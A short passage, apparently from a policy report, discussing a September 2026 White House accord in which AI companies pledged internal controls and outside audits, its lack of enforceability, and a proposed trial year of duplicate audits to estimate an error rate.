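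The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*. Five of the six appear in the index, the same five as in the American-only settlement. As of early October the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company facing a $113 million fee could withdraw. A levy would need a law that requires the audits and lets the regulator see the results.

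Until such a law exists, auditors could fill in the list for a year without any payments depending on the results. If two teams audited the same companies separately, their results would give a measured error rate to replace the one in twenty assumed here, and the regulator could drop any item on which the teams often disagreed.
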